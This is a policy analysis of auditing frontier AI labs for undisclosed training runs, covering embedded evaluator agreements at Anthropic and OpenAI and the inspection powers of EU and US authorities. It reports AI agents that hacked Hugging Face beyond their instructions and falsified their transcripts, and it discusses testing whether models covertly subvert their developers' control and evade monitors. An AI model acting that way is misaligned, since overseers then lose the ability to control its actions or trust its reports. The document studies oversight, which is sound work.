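The two reports of 26 August do not confirm each other. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work for its own report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The investigators describe the instructions in general terms, saying that the agents were told to use one specified vulnerability and that they would fail if they used another approach.

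### What it could not reveal about undisclosed work

The inquiry could not have established whether OpenAI had other undisclosed models. Nobody asked for a full list of models or training runs, and the search rule returned only transcripts that mentioned the message board. If another model had posted there, the investigators might have found it by accident. They traced all but one of the 100 messages they sampled, and the same rate across the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages would leave about 630 without a known author. Some of those could have come from a few agents running another model, although a failed search is a more likely explanation. The inquiry had almost no chance of detecting a project that never used the board, so its failure to find one is almost no evidence that none existed.

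The purpose of the research model remains partly unknown. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model, and the investigators were not allowed to examine whether it had contributed indirectly to commercial products, for example by generating training data for other models. Such use would count as internal deployment, so an auditor checking whether OpenAI had fully disclosed its internal use of AI would need to know about it.

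The investigation's date range excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the further break-ins that OpenAI reported in its own systems after 13 July. The investigators therefore could not judge whether July's events were an isolated failure or part of a longer series that OpenAI had only partly disclosed.

The investigators also had no mandate to ask whether anyone at OpenAI had concealed anything. They asked this about the agents, whose reasoning they could read in the transcripts. Staff messages and interviews could have shown what people at OpenAI knew, but the investigators talked with the nine researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

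## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack lasted six days. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders stay longer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company for weeks or months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such assessors "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

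The contracts were harder to agree. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would carry secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

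### Who got access to what

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded assessor. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that assessors would watch models take shape in training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, though many details were still open. A month later Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

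The agreement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives outside assessors the most access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and so far only METR has reached the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

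OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and sets its own priorities within that run.
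- Transluce is reviewing the tests of model behaviour that OpenAI carries out after training.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Of all these agreements, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have the fullest public terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Internal tools comparable to those of the risk-assessment teams | Selected models, saved training stages, training data and monitoring records |
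| Staff | May share information as they would with a colleague | Only authorised staff may discuss confidential matters |
| Excluded subjects | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI considers infeasible to share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
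| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

### What could lie behind each restriction

OpenAI gives its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code and saved copies of models, but what each assessor receives depends on a task agreed in advance. A model that OpenAI had never mentioned would probably fall outside all four tasks. For example, METR can search the largest reinforcement learning run as it likes, but OpenAI told it about that run.

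Anthropic gives METR more freedom to investigate, though perhaps only as much as a member of its risk-assessment team has. A laboratory may keep some projects secret from most of its staff, so the value of employee-like access depends on which employee's access the assessor gets. In October METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. That is a sensible standard for studying how models behave, but someone looking for undisclosed training runs would learn more with the access given to the engineers who assign chips to jobs or the finance staff who pay for them.

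Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Small projects may leave few other written records, and an assessor who finds a suspicious run would need the messages to establish intent. At Anthropic, METR's tools presumably give it access to staff messages, since the company's own risk assessors would need them, but press accounts do not itemise the tools.

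The approved list of interviewees is probably the most serious restriction in Apollo's agreement. OpenAI says that Apollo can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but Apollo can only ask for people it knows about, and it would have no reason to name the staff of a hidden project. If a laboratory had 1,000 technical staff and ten worked on such a project, an assessor who interviewed 50 people at random would have about a 40% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company writes the list, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving all ten off.

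The list also discourages employees from coming forward. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone not on it approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted employee who wanted to reveal a project would therefore have to let the company know about the conversation first. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to make other staff more cautious. METR had proposed private staff interviews the day before its agreement with Anthropic became public.

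Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, because a series of refusals would look bad. However, readers would not know whether the refusals concerned a hidden model or a minor trade secret.

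Some exclusions cover whole subjects. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models, meaning how their parts are arranged, because METR may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. This exclusion could hide research into a new kind of model, which might matter for safety if, for instance, the model did more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. The exclusion of customer data could hide a version of a model built for a single client. Legally privileged material might include advice on whether the company had to disclose a project.

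OpenAI's grounds for withholding information from Apollo are much broader. Almost any unreleased model contains intellectual property, and nearly all work on hacking or biology carries a security risk. If OpenAI interpreted these terms in its own favour, it could withhold an entire training run from Apollo without breaking the agreement. OpenAI may still have agreed to the terms in good faith. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that judging a model's risks can require information that the laboratories consider crucial property.

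If an assessment has a time limit, a company can delay a project until it ends. Transluce has six weeks, with eight more planned for early 2027, and a company could easily delay a small project for that long. Postponing a large training run for Apollo's four months would cost far more, since expensive chips would stand idle or do other work. Reuters did not mention an end date in its account of METR's agreement at Anthropic. An assessor who may return at any time is harder to wait out. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

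Mother Jones notes that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team. A company might use this power to keep out a former employee who knows where to look.

### What the public learns

An assessor who finds a project may not be allowed to disclose it. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Some laboratories' existing contracts go further and bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a contract that Reuters saw.

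METR has stronger rights at Anthropic. The company can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes both terms. These terms would help if Anthropic wanted to remove every reference to an undisclosed model. METR could not name the model, but it could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something important without good reason.

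METR's 5 November report gives some idea of how redaction works in practice, although METR did this work separately and began it before the embedded arrangement. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

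METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

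The difference is small and does not show that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone, but an outsider with only the public version could not have found it. An auditor looking for a concealed project would make the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, for instance by checking the list of models a company gives a regulator against the list its directors receive.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

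Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is the most relevant to undisclosed projects. To support it, Apollo would need either records of all internal use or good reason to think a sample was representative.

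In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. He complained that the company had taken the assessment to cover only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Chen was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions during the talks. Infobae gives both accounts, based on reporting by TechCrunch.

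Both accounts may be accurate. The run Chen described is a reinforcement learning run, which is one stage in the training of one model, even if it used more computing power than any other such run at OpenAI. If so, the disagreement is about whether one run is enough. OpenAI's November announcement promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage of its work. If OpenAI offered only a single run, it offered less than the announcement suggested, unless it planned to add the rest later.

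Outsiders can't tell who was right from what the two men published. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. The correspondence about the scope of the assessment would probably settle the question.

Experts TechCrunch consulted thought a limit like the one Meinke described would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' aims. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient" for Apollo's task. I think their criticism holds for internal use even if Chen's account is correct.

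 A training run shows how a model behaves while it is learning, and reveals little about the jobs that staff later give it.

Some critics object that auditors have to negotiate for access at all. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were happening at all, given Altman's public promise. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilot also has a gap that more access would not fill. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

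### Who should audit

A company's internal auditors already have building passes, computer accounts and some idea of what the file names mean. They can work all year, and they add little risk of leaks. If they report to the board rather than to management, they may be the best people to find work that staff have hidden from the company's leaders. They are much less useful when the leaders are hiding something, because the leaders influence their careers and can limit their budget.

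Law firms know how to interview reluctant witnesses and search large collections of messages, which suits them to establishing intent. Few have the technical skill to recognise a disguised training run, though they can hire engineers. Their main weakness is that they work for a client, and when that client is the company under audit, it normally decides whether anyone else may read the findings. Legal privilege can also keep the findings from other auditors. For example, METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes privileged material.

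Commercial firms can supply many people quickly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded assessment. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work for other AI developers. Accenture's staff should therefore learn what ordinary research looks like at several laboratories, which would help them notice something unusual.

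Accenture also has a clear conflict of interest. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's assessments. Accenture could therefore lose other business over an unwelcome finding. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Nothing public suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings, but the joint business group seems to conflict with the first condition.

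Anthropic says that funding for outside assessors should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. A pooled fund would stop the company from paying its assessor directly, but the company could still choose the assessor. The change would make little difference unless the company gave up that choice too.

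Goodfire's position at OpenAI is harder to judge. thezvi compares its work to contract work because it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that the firm values its independence. Still, a firm that assesses models it helped to improve is partly reviewing its own work.

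Among non-profit evaluators, METR has the most experience with this kind of access. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably withstand the financial effect of losing a company's goodwill, but losing access would hurt it more. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

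Any assessor that holds several laboratories' secrets becomes a target for thieves. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March, and in May had probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Working on the laboratory's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic and Apollo does at OpenAI, keeps most secrets inside the laboratory. But the laboratory could then see what the assessors search for and learn that they were getting close to a hidden project.

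METR also separates its team at Anthropic from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This protects Anthropic but makes it harder for METR to combine clues. In July, one supplier's configuration error connected incidents at several laboratories, and an assessor confined to one of them might have missed the connection.

Staffing is a problem for every non-profit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. The scale of Anthropic's look-back review supports him. If six people divided its roughly 481 million transcripts among themselves and spent one minute on each, working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, they would need about 670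 years. They will have to rely on sampling and AI tools, so they could easily miss a small project.

Government institutes have technical skill and don't need to sell anything to the laboratories. The American institute, CAISI, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government staff may also have access to classified intelligence that could point to a hidden project.

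But the institutes' agreements with OpenAI are voluntary, and the British institute's recent experience shows how easily an institute can lose access. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before release. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro could not get confirmation from either company for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before release, so OpenAI had not ended its access entirely.

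No kind of auditor on this list combines technical skill, independence, enough staff and the power to demand records. In a workable team, non-profit or government specialists would probably lead the technical search, lawyers who do not represent the company would conduct interviews, and a public authority would compel answers. Internal auditors could help the team navigate the company.

### How much assurance an audit can give

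The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which relies heavily on information from the company.
- **Level 2** requires more access to non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the organisation more widely.
- **Level 3** reduces the dependence on the company further, but still cannot rule out significant deception.
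- **Level 4** requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

OpenAI's pilots fit the first level best, since each has a narrow task and most have a short, fixed term. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to the second because METR can look beyond a single system and talk to staff more freely. Neither arrangement comes near the fourth level. At both companies, the assessors mostly read records that the company keeps and could alter.

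At the highest level, auditors must be able to rule out a concealed training run. To do so, they would need to know that a false list of runs would conflict with some other record, and that the company could not change both. They would presumably need data directly from the chips or suppliers, permission to inspect any site, and enough people to follow up discrepancies. An assessment that only confirms the company's own work provides much less assurance. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, lists such confirmation among the main purposes of outside assessment, and describes it as checking how the developer carried out its assessments and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. A company could pass that check while leaving a whole model out of its assessments.

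In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready even to talk about auditing. She argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that could be clearly proved or disproved, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would prefer making the evidence public to relying on assessors' private judgement.

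Her argument is strong for the claims Apollo has to assess, such as whether training gave a model an incentive to subvert its developers. It is weaker for undisclosed projects. A single missing run would disprove the claim "These are all the training runs above a certain size since 1 June", and auditors don't need a mature science of AI behaviour to test it.

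## What the European Commission can demand from AI developers

The European Commission can demand the access that the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate for. Its power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and AI systems, the products built on models. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office first used them within the month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

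### Requests for information

An inquiry would normally begin with a request under *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text). The Commission can ask a provider, a company that develops a model and places it on the market, for the technical documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request.

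The provider must answer. Its lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about models and their training. However, the provider searches its own records, as in the Hugging Face inquiry.

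### Evaluating a model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause across the EU. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation.

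The European Commission can demand much more access than OpenAI offered Apollo. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the model's weights (its parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure, and allows for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission must specify the means and the time limit in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, a protection that assessors working under contract on a laboratory's own computers do not have.

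When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's business with Anthropic would count against it. METR's access agreements might too, although the rules don't automatically exclude anyone with such ties. A provider can object to an expert but cannot choose one.

The company also has less control over what becomes public. Once formal proceedings are open, the Commission can require the company to justify each claim of confidentiality, and can disclose information over the company's objections if an overriding interest justifies it. Experts must keep any secrets they learn confidential.

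Article 92's main weakness for finding hidden work is that it covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Commission has to know which model it wants to evaluate. Employee-level access to that model would not entitle the Commission to search the company's computers for other models.

### Measures and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures from a provider. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The implementing regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. These powers mostly concern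 whether a model is available in the EU, and would be hard to use against a training run in another country.

Under *Article 101* of the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer its questions or answering them misleadingly, ignoring a measure it requested, or refusing it access to a model. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission could punish a false list of models without proving that anyone meant to deceive it, which is usually the hardest part of a concealment case.

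Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The company can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but if the conduct is continuing, the period starts only when it stops. Each request for information restarts the period, up to an overall limit that is normally ten years. If failing to report a model counts as continuing conduct, a company could not avoid a fine simply by staying silent for five years.

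### When a company must report a model

A general-purpose model falls into the strictest category, models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. *Article 52* of the European Commission's text requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of when "it becomes known" that it will, which can be long before training ends. Using 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% efficiency, training would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A company that reserves those chips for a two-month training run therefore knows on the first day that the model will cross the threshold.

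The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but only in the notification. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it may designate that model as posing systemic risk.

### Models that never reach the market

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether these duties apply before a model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release. A company could therefore argue that a model still in training is outside the Act and needs no notification.

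That argument is weak if the company plans to sell the model in the EU. The words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have little use if no duty could arise before release. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission takes the same view in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which tells providers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

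A model that the company intends to keep for itself is a harder case. On the narrow reading, a company that never places a model on the EU market isn't the provider of that model. This reading is based on Article 2, which covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Recital 97 supports it, because it would exempt a company's own model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

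The broad reading relies on the next sentence of the same recital, under which models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Its supporters can also question whether a use is purely internal, since a model that generates training data for a commercial chatbot may well be essential to that product. The research exemptions also have limits. The one in Article 2(6), quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), covers only models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, so a laboratory could hardly rely on it for a model that also maintains its commercial systems.

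The narrow reading is probably stronger for a model with no connection to any product, because a recital can help interpret a law's articles but cannot add a duty to them. The case for notification improves the more the model contributes to something the company sells in Europe, although the articles don't clearly treat this as placing the model on the market.

In April 2026 the Commission was talking to Anthropic about cybersecurity models that were not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed to Anthropic's duty to assess and reduce risks under the EU's code of practice. Companies sign that code voluntarily, so the talks don't establish what the AI Act requires.

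### Can officials enter a laboratory?

Articles 91 and 92 do not give officials a right to enter a building, and neither does the implementing regulation. The regulation allows the Commission to demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but the company provides that access.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, created inspection powers. Under the new rules, set out in *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI Office staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question employees and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, they can call on national authorities, including the police. They can also order a company to keep data, which would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's repair erased the agents' early messages.

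These powers apply to AI systems. According to *Article 75* in the European Commission's text, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, treat the Commission's authority over models separately, under Article 88. Officials inspecting a chatbot might find records of an unreported model, and could perhaps use them, since Article 75a allows the information to be used for the purposes of the whole Act. But officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and if they were searching for hidden models under another stated purpose, the company would have good grounds to challenge the inspection in court.

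The Commission has long had stronger powers in competition cases. Under Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, its officials can arrive without warning at the offices of a company suspected of price-fixing, and the company must submit if a formal Commission decision ordered the inspection. Article 21 lets them inspect other places, including the homes of managers and staff, with a court's permission. When the member states were negotiating the Omnibus, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the proposed AI inspections to those in competition law.

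| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office | Competition cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a company answer a written request | Yes | Only by formal decision | Only by formal decision |
| Demand access to the model or system | Yes, including weights and source code | Yes | No specific power |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Copy records and question staff on site | No | Yes | Yes |
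| Seal rooms and records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order a company to keep data | No specific power | Yes | No specific power |

The AI Act allows higher fines for obstruction than competition law does, as a share of turnover. In competition cases, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for obstructing an inspection or giving misleading information, and up to 10% for the underlying offence, so a company with a lot to hide may find it cheaper to obstruct. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% for either, although the Commission must take the gravity of the offence into account.

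### The first requests

The Commission had informal contact with the leading laboratories before it used these powers. OpenAI had given it access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on their hacking incidents, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

The first formal requests followed in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so he was probably better placed to know. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a reader of the Omnibus, because a company can decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, but Article 91 contains no such exception for models.

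According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

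etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and notes that the requests do not establish any violation. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or an Article 92 evaluation by early December. None of the published descriptions mentions a request for a full list of training runs, so even complete and honest replies might not reveal an undisclosed model.

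### A model trained outside the EU

Suppose an American developer sells model A in Europe. A former employee reports that the developer is also training model B in Texas, well above the threshold, and has not notified the Commission. The employee could use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool, which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes.

The Commission can write to the developer because the developer is the provider of model A. The Commission should ask for a list of all training runs above a certain size since August 2025, with the purpose of each and any plans for release, because asking only about model B would reveal what the informant knew.

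The developer might admit that model B exists but call it an internal research project outside the Act. It could then refuse to give details, since Article 91 covers only information needed to check compliance. The Commission would reply that it cannot check whether the exemption applies without knowing what model B is for. This is a good argument, but the dispute could go to court while training continues. Product plans, customer contracts or evidence that model B had produced training data for model A would strengthen the Commission's case, but the developer holds most of those records.

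If the developer instead denied that model B existed, the Commission would need proof that it did. It could not demand to evaluate a model it could not identify, and evaluating model A would not give it access to the rest of the Texas data centre. It could not send inspectors there, because even the new powers over AI systems cover only premises in the EU. A European office might hold useful emails, but the AI Office would need to suspect a breach involving an AI system before it could enter.

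The inquiry would probably stall here unless the former employee had kept documents, or a chip supplier or cloud company volunteered records. American authorities might be able to compel more disclosure. With enough evidence, the Commission could fine the developer for its false answer and perhaps keep model B out of Europe. That threat would matter to a company with large European sales, but a developer that sold nothing in the EU could ignore the Commission's first letter.

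## What United States authorities can demand from AI developers

A European Commission inquiry into a model trained in Texas would probably stall because the Commission's officials have no authority there. American officials do have authority, but none of the three main state AI safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, lets them enter a laboratory. The states rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. Federal agencies can make companies hand over documents under general laws, most of which are older than the AI industry.

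### What companies must report to the states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions. All three exempt small experimental models, but they count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, so a company can't exempt a retrained version of a large model by counting only the new computation.

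| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report if lives are in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
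| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company must report an incident only if it fits one of four descriptions. Three of them require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so only the fourth description could apply. The agents falsified their transcripts, and the test they were taking measured hacking, not deception. But OpenAI's lawyers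 could argue that the attack did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

The report can be short. California asks for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A truthful answer could reveal an internal model the state did not know about, though the company would not have to describe what else the model does.

The summaries of internal risk are more promising because they are due even when nothing has gone wrong. However, a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made, so it has nothing to send about a hidden model it never assessed. By not assessing the model, the company might break its own published safety framework, which must explain how it manages risks from internal use. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but officials would have to know about the model to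 notice the omission. Public reports on new models would not help them, because those are due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders.

California's lawmakers had considered stronger rules. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Later changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to another Assembly document. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

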